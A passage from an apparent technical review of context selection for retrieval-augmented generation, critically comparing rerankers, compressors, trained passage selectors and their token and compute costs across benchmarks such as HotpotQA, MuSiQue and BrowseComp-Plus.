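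Bala argues that accuracy follows answer-in-context throughout, but the smaller differences don't fit this well. In one run with the 3B generator, the packer's F1 was 0.036 higher than the rule's. Bala attributes 81% of this lead to 37 questions where only the packer kept the answer. But the packer kept the answer for 64.0% of all questions and the rule for 63.2%, a net difference of four questions, so there were about 33 others where only the rule kept it. The 81% leaves out the F1 the packer lost on those 33. If it lost as much on each of them as it gained on each of the 37, keeping the answer would explain less than a tenth of the lead.

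More complete evidence is another possible reason, since the packer included both gold documents for 289 questions and the rule did so for 256. But with the 14B generator, the packer again included more of the gold documents, yet the answers were worse. Answer-in-context is good at detecting serious packing failures, such as the 24-point drop caused by LLMLingua-2, but less useful for choosing between two reasonable packers.

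### Smaller pieces and stronger rankings

Packing can matter a lot on MuSiQue too when all the evidence is available. *CURATOR* started with candidate pools that contained all the annotated evidence for these questions and used a 120-billion-parameter generator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at four token budgets.

| What fills the context | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
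| Whole chunks, ranked by Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 19.3 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Single sentences, ranked by the same model | 39.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Single sentences, ranked by a trained selector | 48.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 56.8 |

At 128 tokens, ranking sentences instead of chunks doubled the score with the same reranker. Few chunks fit in that budget, and each includes text the question doesn't need. By 2,048 tokens, the methods scored equally well. But the budget at which selection stops mattering depends on the material. On MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports with large tables, whole chunks still scored far below smaller pieces at 2,048 tokens (37.5% against 55.2%).

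A score that rewards variety can also do worse than a good relevance ranking. Huang, Li and Xie (2026), in *Compare Before You Pack*, selected turns from long conversations so that an assistant could answer questions about them. On the LongMemEval-S benchmark with a 1,000-token limit, three generators averaged 78.1% correct answers with plain reranking. They averaged 74.8% with facility location, a coverage method related to the representation part of Bala's score.

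As with the two annual reports, passages with similar wording can contain different facts. For a question about how many days passed between a ukulele lesson and a guitar repair, a method that penalises similarity drops the message about the repair visit because it resembles an earlier message about a plan.

Huang and colleagues put the comparison between turns into the individual scores instead. A trained model reads 32 candidates together and gives each one a probability p of supporting the answer. Suppose a supporting turn is worth R and a distracting one costs D. The expected value of including a turn is then

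$$pR - (1-p)D = (R + D)(p - \tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{D}{R + D}$$

A turn is worth including only if p is above τ. The system uses τ = 0.05, which treats the harm from a distracting turn as one nineteenth of the benefit from a supporting turn. It then finds the set of turns with the largest sum of p − τ that fits the token limit. Solving this exactly takes about 0.2 milliseconds because there are only 32 candidates, so a greedy approximation is unnecessary.

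This method reached 80.7% on LongMemEval-S with prompts of about 600 tokens, compared with 1,500 for plain reranking. It did no better than reranking on a benchmark whose questions draw on nearly five conversations each. Adding scores can evidently work well, as long as the model that produces them is also given the other candidates.

### Selecting text or compressing it

Another way to meet a tight limit is to keep only some of the words from every passage. LLMLingua-2 does this without using the question, and in Bala's test its F1 was 0.326, well below the 0.400 for filling by relevance. It used only about 130 tokens, but filling by relevance still scored 0.368 with a budget of 128. Deleting words can break up both the answer and the sentence that explains it.

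*EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on HotpotQA. Its method reranks 30 retrieved documents, keeps ten, and uses a trained model to pick sentences from those. LongLLMLingua is a compressor that does use the question. The figures are the percentage of responses that contain the reference answer.

| Context | Times shorter | Gemma 2 9B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
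|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 documents | 1 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 35.8 |
| Top ten after reranking | 3 | 35.2 | | |
| LLMLingua-2 | 5 | 25.0 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
| LongLLMLingua | 5 | 31.8 | 43.6 | 35.8 |
| Selected sentences (EffComp) | about 40 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

The selected sentences matched or beat both compressors with about an eighth of their text, except with GPT-4o mini, where they fell short by less than a point. LongLLMLingua did better than LLMLingua-2 with all three generators, so selection's advantage probably comes partly from using the question. EffComp's selector was trained on HotpotQA, which helps it here. On NQ, it scored 29.0% with Gemma, slightly below the 30.1% for all 30 documents but well above the 23.8% for LLMLingua-2. Oddly, every method that shortened the text raised Claude's score, including the one that hurt the other two generators most.

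Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found a case where deleting words works better than selecting sentences. They cut short paragraphs from MultiRC, which has several questions for each paragraph, to a quarter of their length. Either gpt-6-luna selected the sentences it judged necessary for one question, or LLMLingua-2 deleted words. gpt-6-luna then answered that question and the others from the shortened paragraphs. It answered the other questions correctly 80.8% of the time with LLMLingua-2, compared with 67.9% with the selected sentences. LLMLingua-2 also did better on the question that had guided the selection.

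The format of the test may explain much of the conflict with Bala's result. In MultiRC, the model only has to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, so it can manage with fragments that keep the main content words, whereas Bala's generator has to produce the answer. Yao and colleagues also found the reverse order on Evidence Inference, a set of claims about clinical trials, where sentence selection beat LLMLingua-2 on later claims. In records of AI agents at work, where later steps need exact identifiers, sentence selection beat random deletion, while LLMLingua-2 showed no detectable gain. Whole sentences therefore seem safer when the answer depends on an exact name, number or code.

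Gains from a shorter context may also shrink as generators improve. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 generators on the same 500 HotpotQA questions, with all ten paragraphs and with compressed text that was identical for every generator. Compressing with RECOMP raised the weakest generator's exact match by 23.8 points and barely changed the strongest one's (−0.2), so the gap between them fell from 31.8 points to 7.8. Another compressor, EXIT, preserved 84% of the gap but raised the average score by only 1.7 points.

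A result from a 3B generator could thus mostly reflect a weak model's trouble with irrelevant text. This is less of a concern for the packer's lead over filling by relevance, because both contexts in that comparison are about equally short and the lead was no smaller at 32B parameters than at 3B. Even a strong generator has to rely on memory or guess when the context lacks a necessary fact.

### Finding the missing link

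A packer cannot include a document that the search never returned, so *AdaGATE* (Guo, Wang and Wang, 2026) lets the system search again. A language model lists the facts in the current passages and identifies what is missing. The system searches for the missing facts and also runs some queries based directly on the question, in case the model has misjudged the gap. Each candidate passage scores higher for filling a gap, confirming an uncertain fact, adding something new or matching the question, and lower for resembling a passage already in the set. The system finds the largest drop in the sorted scores, allows two more passages beyond that point, and replaces weaker passages with better ones.

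The test used 200 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini as the generator and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Adaptive-k chooses the number of passages from the gaps between their similarity scores. SEAL-RAG is an earlier system that also tracks missing facts. The versions of SEAL-RAG and AdaGATE in the table could run up to three repair rounds. Evidence F1 compares the selected documents with the gold ones. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers added reworded copies of the gold passages to the collection.

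| Method | Passages | Tokens | Evidence F1 | Correct | Correct with copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three from the search | 3.0 | 364 | 0.601 | 58.5% | 47.5% |
| Adaptive-k | 8.6 | 1,116 | 0.408 | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| SEAL-RAG | 1.0 | 136 | 0.549 | 68.5% | 65.0% |
| AdaGATE | 3.0 | 370 | 0.620 | 64.5% | 59.5% |

AdaGATE had the best evidence F1 but not the best answers. Evidence F1 penalises every extra document, while a generator may still answer well with several extra ones if they come with the missing fact. SEAL-RAG's accuracy with a single passage suggests that GPT-4o mini could also answer many of the questions without the retrieved evidence. With 200 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance. With scrambled and unrelated passages added instead, AdaGATE's accuracy fell to 57.5%, slightly below the 59.5% for the top three search results.

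The experiment provides little evidence about tight budgets because the system retrieved only three passages per query, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the 3,000-token limit never constrained the context. The token counts also seem to cover only the final context, not the model calls used to list facts and find gaps.

*PAGE-RAG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks deeper into the top 20 candidates instead of searching again. It links neighbouring sentences and sentences that mention the same person, place or thing, then scores chains of linked sentences. A link through a rare name counts for more than one through a name that appears in many candidates, since a common name can link unrelated sentences. The system goes through the chains from the highest score down, adds those that contribute something new, and gives the generator five sentences.

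To answer one MuSiQue question, a system must find when the first mosque opened in the place where the Tobolar Copra plant is located. The first five search results were mostly about mosques in other countries, and the generator answered "1970". The sentence placing the plant in Majuro, in the Marshall Islands, ranked 13th, and the sentence dating Majuro's first mosque to September 2012 ranked 15th. PAGE-RAG moved both into the top five, and the generator answered correctly.

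With the selection step, average answer F1 across HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiQA was 65.0, compared with 58.0 for the top five sentences from NV-Embed-v2, the embedding search that supplied the candidates. The gain given in the paper's abstract, 3.3 points, doesn't match these averages. Adding the same step to eight other retrieval systems improved all of them, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Without link scoring, average F1 fell to 50.6, well below the plain search.

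Deng and colleagues did not test an ordinary reranker on the same 20 candidates, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires chains of sentences. Adding ten unrelated documents to the HotpotQA pool also reduced the method's F1 from 70.9 to 66.9, below the plain search's 67.8. These documents would hardly have affected the plain search because they came from outside its top 20.

The selector closest to Bala's packer comes from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Li and Yu, in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, chose 24 of 100 supplied segments greedily. At each step, the next segment is the one with the highest value of

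$$g_{\text{new}}(d \mid S) + 0.4\,\text{BM25}(q,d) + \frac{0.2}{1 + n(d)}$$

The first term adds up the words, word pairs and three-word phrases in d that the chosen segments lack, giving more weight to those that few candidates contain. In the last term, n(d) is the number of segments already chosen from the same website. Small models then shorten each segment to at most 55 words, and a larger model writes an answer with citations.

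On 20 topics, this system scored 0.35 for essential facts fully covered by the answer, compared with 0.18 for a simpler version. Both versions used the same 24 segments and differed only in how they shortened them and wrote the answer, so the gap doesn't show whether greedy selection helped. Li and Yu nevertheless take the gap as evidence that selecting and organising material matters more than polishing the text.

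The formula may also mostly favour long segments with unusual wording. With 100 candidates, a word pair found in only one segment adds log(101/2), or about 3.9 points. A word of the question adds at most about 3.7 points through the BM25 term, and a new website adds 0.2. The paper mentions no rescaling of these terms. Comparing the selected segments with the top 24 by BM25, using the same model to write both answers, would show whether the selection helps.

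## Training a selector on the generator's results

The packing scores above are hand-written formulas that don't account for the generator. Measuring how much each passage improves the generator's answer is too slow for a live system and requires the correct answer. A developer can instead make these measurements in advance, on questions with known answers, and train a smaller model to predict them. For a new question, this selector needs only the question and the candidate passages.

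A trained selector can improve answers for reasons that have little to do with utility. It may have been trained on questions like those in the test, keep fewer passages than the method it is compared with, or select smaller pieces of text. The gains are therefore hard to interpret without controls, such as a second selector trained on the same questions with relevance labels.

### Copying a large model's judgments

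Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) included that control in *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave Qwen3-32B 20 passages for each of 100,000 web-search questions. The model drafted an answer and then listed the passages it judged useful. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to reproduce both the draft and the list, a technique known as distillation. For the control, they trained another copy of the small model to reproduce the large model's relevance rankings for the same questions. The usefulness labels were the large model's stated judgments, not measurements of how the passages changed a generator's answers.

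The selector works down the list of 100 candidates returned by the search. It reads the first 20 passages and selects the useful ones. It then carries up to ten of these into the next prompt, fills the remaining places with new passages and selects again, so each draft answer can draw on the best evidence found so far.

The table shows token F1 with candidate passages from an embedding search. The researchers tried eight cut-offs for the relevance ranker, from 5 to 100 passages.

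| Passages | HotpotQA, Llama 8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | NQ, Llama 8B | NQ, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ranker, top five | 0.497 | 0.540 | 0.599 | 0.602 |
| Relevance ranker, best cut-off | 0.497 | 0.543 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| Utility selector | 0.536 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.610 |

The selector beats the best cut-off by a statistically significant margin on HotpotQA but not on NQ. Its advantage on HotpotQA probably comes from leaving passages out, since the ranker's top five included more of the gold documents (73.0%, compared with 63.7% for the selector). Each question has two gold documents, and the selector's precision and recall imply that it kept about 2.2 passages per question. The ranker always supplied at least five, and Llama did best with that minimum. Zhang and colleagues did not test the ranker's top two or three, which might have closed much of the gap.

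Distillation closed roughly two thirds of the gap between the untrained small model and the large model on both HotpotQA and NQ. With BM25 candidates from HotpotQA, Llama's F1 was 0.439 when the untrained small model selected the passages, 0.506 after training, and 0.546 when the large model selected them.

### Removing passages one at a time

*Context-Picker* labels passages by testing whether a generator can still answer correctly without them. For each training question, the system searches with both the question and its correct answer, so that the candidates are likely to include the evidence. A generator answers from these candidates, and a judge model compares the answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the system discards the question. Otherwise, it removes passages one at a time, rerunning the generator after each removal and restoring the passage if the answer becomes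 wrong. It stops when removing any remaining passage would make the answer wrong.

This procedure avoids leave-one-out's problem with duplicates because each removal is permanent. Once one copy is gone, removing the other would make the answer wrong, so the procedure keeps it. The resulting set is minimal, but it may not be the smallest possible. If passage X answers the question alone and Y and Z answer it together, the procedure removes X if it tests X first, leaving two passages instead of one.

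The selector then learns by reinforcement learning: it tries several selections for a question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. For a selection S and a mined minimal set G, the reward is

$$R(S) = \text{coverage} - \gamma\,\frac{|S| - |G|}{|G| + m} \qquad \text{if } |S| \le |G| + m$$

Coverage is the share of G that S includes, γ sets the penalty for extra passages, and m is the number of extra passages allowed. A selection that exceeds this limit earns 0, and a malformed reply earns −1. If G has three passages and m is 2, a selection of five that includes all of G earns 1 − 0.4γ, and adding a sixth passage reduces the reward to 0. Training starts with a large m so that the selector learns to find all the evidence, and then lowers it.

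The next table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model accepted. LoCoMo contains questions about very long conversations, and MultiFieldQA contains mostly factual questions about long documents. DynamicRAG is an earlier reranker that is also trained with reinforcement learning, with judged answer quality as its reward.

| Selection | LoCoMo | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | MuSiQue |
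|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of passages | 62.2 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 39.0 |
| DynamicRAG | 67.5 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 50.5 |
| *Context-Picker*, first stage | 68.1 | 87.3 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 47.6 |
| *Context-Picker*, both stages | 70.6 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 70.2 | 52.2 |

The gains over a fixed number of passages are large on the multi-hop datasets, but DynamicRAG achieved most of them without any mined sets. Aiming for the fewest passages can also lower scores. On MultiFieldQA, the second stage lowered the selector's score by almost five points, leaving it below the score for a fixed number of passages, possibly because the selector had cut passages that were helpful but not strictly necessary.

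When the researchers skipped the generous first stage and started with the strict reward, accuracy on LoCoMo fell to 56.5%, below the accuracy with a fixed number of passages. They think this happens because an untrained selector rarely picks a small set that contains all the evidence and gets no reward for a large one, so it learns to choose too few passages.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

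Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a selector to predict each passage's leave-one-out value, which is how much the likelihood of the correct answer falls when that passage is removed from the full set of candidates. The system keeps every passage with a positive predicted value, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. It removes near-duplicates first, because each would have little leave-one-out value while the other remained. Two passages that state the same fact in different words could still reduce each other's value in this way.

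The selector is a small model that uses a BERT-based encoder to read the question with each passage, then another layer to compare the passages before scoring them. Training it is hard because about 80% of passages have a value near zero, so a model that always predicts zero would seldom be far off. The researchers therefore dropped many uninformative examples and made new ones by mixing helpful passages with passages from unrelated questions. Without these changes, exact match on NQ with Llama fell from 42.5% to 37.7%, below the 39.1% for an ordinary reranker.

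The table shows exact match for NQ and F1 for the other datasets, both as percentages. Each question had ten candidates. The last row is oracle selection, which uses measured values instead of predictions.

| Passages | NQ, Llama 8B | NQ, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, Llama 8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2WikiQA, Llama 8B | 2WikiQA, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 37.0 | 38.5 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 24.4 | 33.7 |
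| Top five from the BGE reranker | 39.1 | 39.5 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 25.9 | 34.5 |
| Trained selector | 42.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 48.7 |
| Measured values (oracle) | 45.8 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 30.7 | 49.1 |

The selector clearly beat the reranker in five of the six columns and often came close to the oracle. Its predictions also had a rank correlation above 0.75 with the measured values on every task. The paper reports an average improvement of 15.03% over "leading baselines". Over the eight tasks and two generators, the version in the table improves on using all ten passages by about 15% in relative terms. However, its average lead over the strongest competitor on each task is only about 1%, although some of those competitors also retrain the generator.

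The experiment also lacks a relevance model trained on the same questions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the selector needs separate training for each task, but they used the BGE reranker without further training. Some of the selector's gain could therefore come from training on each dataset and its typical evidence. Training the same small network on relevance labels would show how much the generator's feedback contributes.

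### Rewarding evidence of the right difficulty

A selector can also learn directly from whether the generator succeeds. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, took an unusual approach to this with a system called BAR-RAG. The selector proposes eight sets of five passages from 25 candidates, and the generator answers ten times from each set. If p is the share of correct answers, the main part of the reward is

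$$R(S) = \min\left(\frac{p}{c},\; \frac{1-p}{1-c}\right), \qquad c = 0.5$$

A set of passages scores 1 if it leads to five correct answers out of ten, 0.4 if it leads to two or eight, and 0 if it leads to none or ten. Smaller terms in the score favour relevant passages and sets of the right size.

The purpose of this goal is to find good practice material for the generator, which learns little from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The selector therefore looks for evidence that is sufficient but difficult to use. This would be a strange goal for choosing passages in a working system, because it penalises evidence that makes the right answer certain. The generator then trains on the selected sets, also by reinforcement learning, and the two steps alternate for three rounds. Afterwards the system discards the selector, and the trained generator reads the top five passages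 from an ordinary search.

BAR-RAG is therefore mainly a way to train a generator. Its reported average gain of 10.3 points in exact match, over three models and seven datasets, matches its gain over an untrained generator with the same search. The gain is about 9.0 points over the baseline with a reranker, and about 5.8 over a generator fine-tuned on retrieved passages in the ordinary way. In conference slides, however, Sun and colleagues describe the 10.3 points as a gain over the strongest RAG and reranking baselines.

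Removing one component at a time separates the selector's contribution from the generator's. The figures below are exact match percentages, and the first row comes from the main results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | NQ | PopQA | HotpotQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, untrained generator | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Full BAR-RAG | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Without selector training | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
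| Without generator training | 39.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Selector trained on unfiltered questions | 42.6 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 35.6 |

Training the selector adds 2.0 points to the mean, and training the generator adds 7.4. On HotpotQA, the system did better without selector training. Training the generator on ordinary search results keeps about 84% of the total gain over the untrained generator.

The version without generator training still scored 5.2 points above the ordinary system. Since its generator is unchanged, the selector presumably chose the passages during this test, although the paper doesn't explain the set-up. If so, this is the study's best evidence that the selector can improve answers directly.

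Training the selector on poorly chosen questions can also hurt performance. Selector training normally leaves out questions that the generator almost always or almost never answers correctly. Without this filter, the mean fell to 35.6, which is 6.6 points lower than with no selector training.

### Learning from labels of supporting evidence

*CURATOR* uses labels that record which sentences support the answer in HotpotQA, 2WikiQA and QAMPARI (whose questions have many correct answers), with no generator involved in the labeling. It starts from one of Perplexity's decision models, which can judge many sentences in a single run, using all of them as context. This should help with multi-hop questions, where one sentence may only make sense next to another.

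The original model became less accurate as the number of sentences grew. With eight candidates from QAMPARI, it scored a supporting sentence above a distractor 78.5% of the time, but with 256 candidates this fell to 68.3%. Training on single sentences raised both figures, to 85.8% and 75.6%, but the decline was just as steep. Training on groups of up to 16 sentences almost eliminated the decline (90.6% and 91.0%), and the final model, trained on groups of up to 128, reached 91.0% and 95.4%. The single-sentence version was trained on only one of the three datasets, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training on groups.

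The paper reports that, at 128 tokens, the trained selector led to answers 17.4% better than those of the strongest baselines. This figure averages two relative gains, which in percentage points are 8.4 on MuSiQue and 6.0 on the financial questions of MultiHiertt. On MultiHiertt, as on MuSiQue, using smaller pieces of text helped more than using the trained selector. An ordinary reranker scored 9.0% with whole chunks and 42.4% with sentences and table cells, and the trained selector raised this to 48.4%. At 2,048 tokens, the trained selector no longer beat the reranker using the same small pieces (55.1% against 55.2%).

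Judging sentences together did not by itself clearly improve on the ordinary reranker. Before the additional training, the decision model scored about the same as the reranker on MuSiQue at 128 tokens (40.3% against 39.7%) and lower on MultiHiertt (38.3% against 42.4%).

Training improved recall of the labelled evidence much more than it improved answers. At 512 tokens on MuSiQue, the trained model selected every labelled sentence for about 31 times as many questions as the original model, but correct answers rose only from 47.1% to 55.7%. Evidently the generator could often answer without some of those sentences. A selector trained on utility might learn to leave them out and save space, but the experiments did not include one. They do show that smaller pieces and joint training can help without any signal from the generator.

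### Covering different views

Some questions have no single correct answer. A useful reply to a question about why people did or didn't vote should include people who voted, people who chose not to and people who were not eligible. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, trained a selector for such questions. It values a passage by the number of views it adds to those already in the context:

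$$\Delta(d \mid S) = |V(d) \setminus V(S)|$$

Here V(d) is the set of views that passage d supports, and V(S) is the set already covered. If the context has a statement from one voter, a second voter's statement adds 0, and a statement from someone ineligible to vote adds 1.

The views are labelled only in the training data, so the selector has to predict the gain from other signals. It is a linear formula with 18 inputs, including the passage's relevance, its length and its similarity to the passages already chosen. During training, the system takes a partly filled context and two candidates, one of which adds more views. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

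$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot (x^{+} - x^{-})}\right)$$

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the inputs for the better and the worse candidate. The loss falls as the better candidate's score rises above the other's. For a new question, the selector adds passages greedily, recalculating the scores each time.

This resembles maximal marginal relevance (MMR), but the weights come from data. The next table gives the average percentage of views covered with a budget of 1,024 tokens. RichRAG is a 7-billion-parameter ranker that the researchers trained on the same benchmarks.

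| Selection | World Values Survey | Perspectrum | ArgKP | European Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test questions | 6 | 97 | 6 | 34 |
| Embedding similarity | 78.3 | 91.3 | 100 | 73.1 |
| AdaGReS | 71.7 | 75.1 | 97.6 | 66.5 |
| MMR | 91.7 | 93.0 | 100 | 84.3 |
| Learned, ignoring the chosen passages | 79.8 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 82.9 |
| Learned marginal viewpoint utility | 100 | 94.6 | 100 | 88.9 |
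| RichRAG | 81.7 | 89.1 | 92.3 | 95.7 |

The learned selector has the best average, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The six questions from the World Values Survey cover only three topics, each worded two ways, and the selector's whole lead over MMR there comes from one topic, perceptions of corruption. On the European Social Survey, the lead is 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 11.8. The results also depend on the embedding model, as the selector did worse than MMR on the World Values Survey in an earlier version of the test that used a different one. AdaGReS, whose own experiments did not include MMR, covered fewer views than MMR on all four benchmarks, though it was not designed for this task.

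Information about the passages already chosen seems to help on some benchmarks. Duan and colleagues kept all 18 inputs but shuffled the ones that depend on the current context. On development questions from the World Values Survey, this lowered ranking quality (NDCG@5) from 0.794 to 0.600. It made no difference on Perspectrum, perhaps because each question has only about nine candidates.

The researchers did not generate any answers, so it is unclear whether a generator would mention every view in its context. The selector also gives all views equal weight, however many people hold them. This suits a survey of positions but could mislead someone who wants to know what most people think.

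### Answers known from memory

A generator that can answer from memory can distort a training signal based on correct answers. If it can answer a question without any passages, the removal procedure in *Context-Picker* can remove them all, because the answer stays correct after each removal. The paper describes no check for this. An empty set is a reasonable label if the only goal is a short prompt for that generator. But it trains the selector to reject good evidence, which is a problem if users need sources or the selector is later used with a different generator.

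Deng and colleagues tried a second way of training their selector, which has a related problem. It rewards the selector when the generator succeeds with the chosen passages, and penalises it when the generator remains confident with only the rejected ones. If the generator can answer without any passages, it may stay confident whatever the selector does, in which case the penalty gives no information about the passages.

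The main BAR-RAG reward has a similar flaw. If the generator can sometimes answer a question without retrieval, it may be right five times out of ten with useless passages, and the selector then gets the maximum reward for choosing them. The filter removes questions that the generator nearly always answers correctly, but not these intermediate cases. Subtracting closed-book accuracy from p would be a simple correction.

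Sun and colleagues tested whether the trained generator relied on its evidence by removing the passages that each answer had cited and running the generator again. Exact match fell from 46.9% to 20.4% on NQ and from 38.8% to 12.2% on HotpotQA, while keeping only the cited passages left it almost unchanged. Most correct answers therefore depended on the cited evidence. The 20.4% on NQ is still higher than the 13.4% that the original generator scored with no passages, so the uncited passages may have helped, or the generator may have learned some answers during training.

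### New generators and new subjects

A selector trained on one generator's results may need retraining if the generator changes. Deng and colleagues tested their method with two generators but did not report how a selector trained for one worked with the other. That test matters because, in the SpecUBench experiments, passage sets that were useful to one generator lost much of their value when given to another. The distilled selector avoids some of this risk. Zhang and colleagues used the same selector with two generators, and on HotpotQA it beat the best relevance cut-off by 3.9 F1 points with Llama and 1.5 with Qwen2.5. The labels used for *CURATOR* don't depend on a generator, so changing the generator would not make them out of date.

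Transfer to new subjects looks more promising. The distilled selector was trained on web searches and still worked on multi-hop questions. The selector for learned marginal viewpoint utility was trained on three benchmarks at a time and tested on development questions from the fourth. It beat MMR on three of the four and tied on ArgKP, where MMR already covered nearly everything.

*CURATOR* reports the broadest test. It trained its selector only on Wikipedia text, then tested it on three other datasets. The table shows the percentage of labelled evidence that the selector chose in each dataset, compared with the better of two baselines (the original decision model and an ordinary reranker).

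| Dataset | Best baseline, 128 tokens | *CURATOR*, 128 tokens | Best baseline, 2,048 tokens | *CURATOR*, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVEROUS) | 40.0 | 50.4 | 91.3 | 96.2 |
| Financial reports (MultiHiertt) | 57.9 | 64.1 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 59.4 | 68.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |

The fact-checking data also comes from Wikipedia, so the financial and legal results are stronger evidence of transfer. Of the three datasets, only the financial reports have results for answer quality, so it is still unknown whether finding more of the evidence in contracts leads to better answers.

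## What selection costs and when it pays

A trained selector does most of its computation before anyone asks a question. Methods that test passages on the generator itself must run those tests for every question, and published reductions in computation can leave them out. Song and colleagues report that information gain pruning shortens the prompt for the final call to the generator by about three quarters, but this figure excludes the calls that score the passages.

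### The full cost of pruning

When the final prompt had room for five passages, pruning cut its average length from 837 tokens to 203, saving 634. But to score the five candidates, the generator has to read each of them once, which takes about 775 tokens at roughly 155 per passage, more than pruning saves. It also writes six drafts of up to 32 tokens each, one per candidate and one with no passage, for up to 192 tokens in total. With 20 candidates, it reads about 3,100 passage tokens and writes up to 672, while the unpruned prompt still contains only five passages.

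This result holds for other passage lengths and thresholds. Without pruning, the generator reads M passages. With pruning, it reads all N candidates and then rereads the ones it keeps. Since N is at least M, pruning can't reduce the total number of tokens if the same model both prunes the passages and writes the answer. The reason to prune in this setup is to get better answers.

Token counts alone understate the cost, because generated tokens are more expensive than input tokens. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin combine the different kinds of token into an effective token cost:

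$$\text{ETC} = I_{\text{new}} + \alpha\, I_{\text{cached}} + \beta\, O$$

Here I_new, I_cached and O are the numbers of new input tokens, cached input tokens and generated tokens. The values used are 0.1 to 0.5 for α and 3 to 7 for β. If another model does the selecting, its cost is multiplied by γ, the computation it needs relative to the generator.

With β = 5 and no caching, the unpruned prompt takes 837 units, not counting the answer. The pruned system takes 203 + 775 + 5 × 192 = 1,938. A smaller scoring model would break even at a γ of about 0.37 with five candidates and 0.10 with 20. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin estimate a γ of 0.32 for Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B paired with gpt-oss-20b. But if a smaller model wrote the drafts, the scores would measure that model's uncertainty instead of the generator's, and Song and colleagues did not test whether that works.

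Caching doesn't help much with the scoring calls, because each contains a different passage and they share little besides the question. It can also weaken the case for pruning in a long conversation, where the model reprocesses the earlier context at every turn. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a shorter context saves only 63 units on each later turn, so pruning five candidates would recover its cost only after 18 more turns.

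Running the scoring calls in parallel reduces the delay but not the price. With enough hardware, all six can run at once, so the user waits for one short draft before the final answer begins.

### How many calls each method needs

The table compares the work needed to choose five of 20 passages. It counts only passage tokens and assumes that drafts stop at 32 tokens. Greedy conditional scoring is greedy selection with the generator as the scorer.

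| Method | Calls | Steps in sequence | Passage tokens read | Draft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 20, small model | 1 | 3,100 | 0 |
| Trained selector that reads the whole list | 1, usually a small model | 1 | 3,100 | 0, unless it drafts an answer |
| Single-passage probing | 21, generator | 1 | 3,100 | up to 672 |
| Greedy conditional scoring | 91, generator | 5 | 40,300 | up to 2,912 |

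Greedy conditional scoring repeats the test for every remaining candidate at each slot, and the prompts grow as the system adds passages. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, reading 40,300 tokens costs 40 cents, while the unpruned prompt with five passages costs less than one cent.

Caching lowers the cost because the calls for each slot start with the same chosen passages. If the new candidate comes last in the prompt, about 26,000 of the 40,300 tokens can come from the cache. With cached tokens billed at a tenth of the normal price, reading all 40,300 costs about 17 cents. The five steps must still run one after another because each depends on the previous choice.

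List-wise rerankers need fewer calls but may process a passage more than once. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin reranked 50 passages in overlapping windows of 20, so the model processed each passage 1.6 times on average.

A reranker can search for more information before ranking, but this is expensive. In *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), models from two vendors searched the web and a library of research papers before ranking datasets. Their rankings tended to improve, but each query cost roughly five to ten times as much and took minutes instead of seconds.

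### Reranking or more reasoning

Reranking also has to be weighed against other uses of the same money or time, such as letting the generator reason for longer. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin compared the two for gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus, using the same model at low reasoning effort as the reranker.

| Reasoning effort | Candidates reranked per search | Correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
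| Low | none | 28.2% | 0.8 |
| Low | 50 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Medium | none | 40.4% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 20 | 54.0% | 16.3 |
| Medium | 50 | 58.0% | 60.0 |
| High | none | 51.2% | 184.7 |
| High | 50 | 63.4% | 150.7 |

Medium effort with 20 reranked candidates was slightly more accurate than high effort without reranking and took less than a tenth of the time. At high effort, reranking saved time, partly because the generator ran fewer searches. The times are total running time divided by the number of questions, with 32 processes running at once, so they measure throughput, and a single user would wait longer than these times for an answer.

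### When sources charge for access

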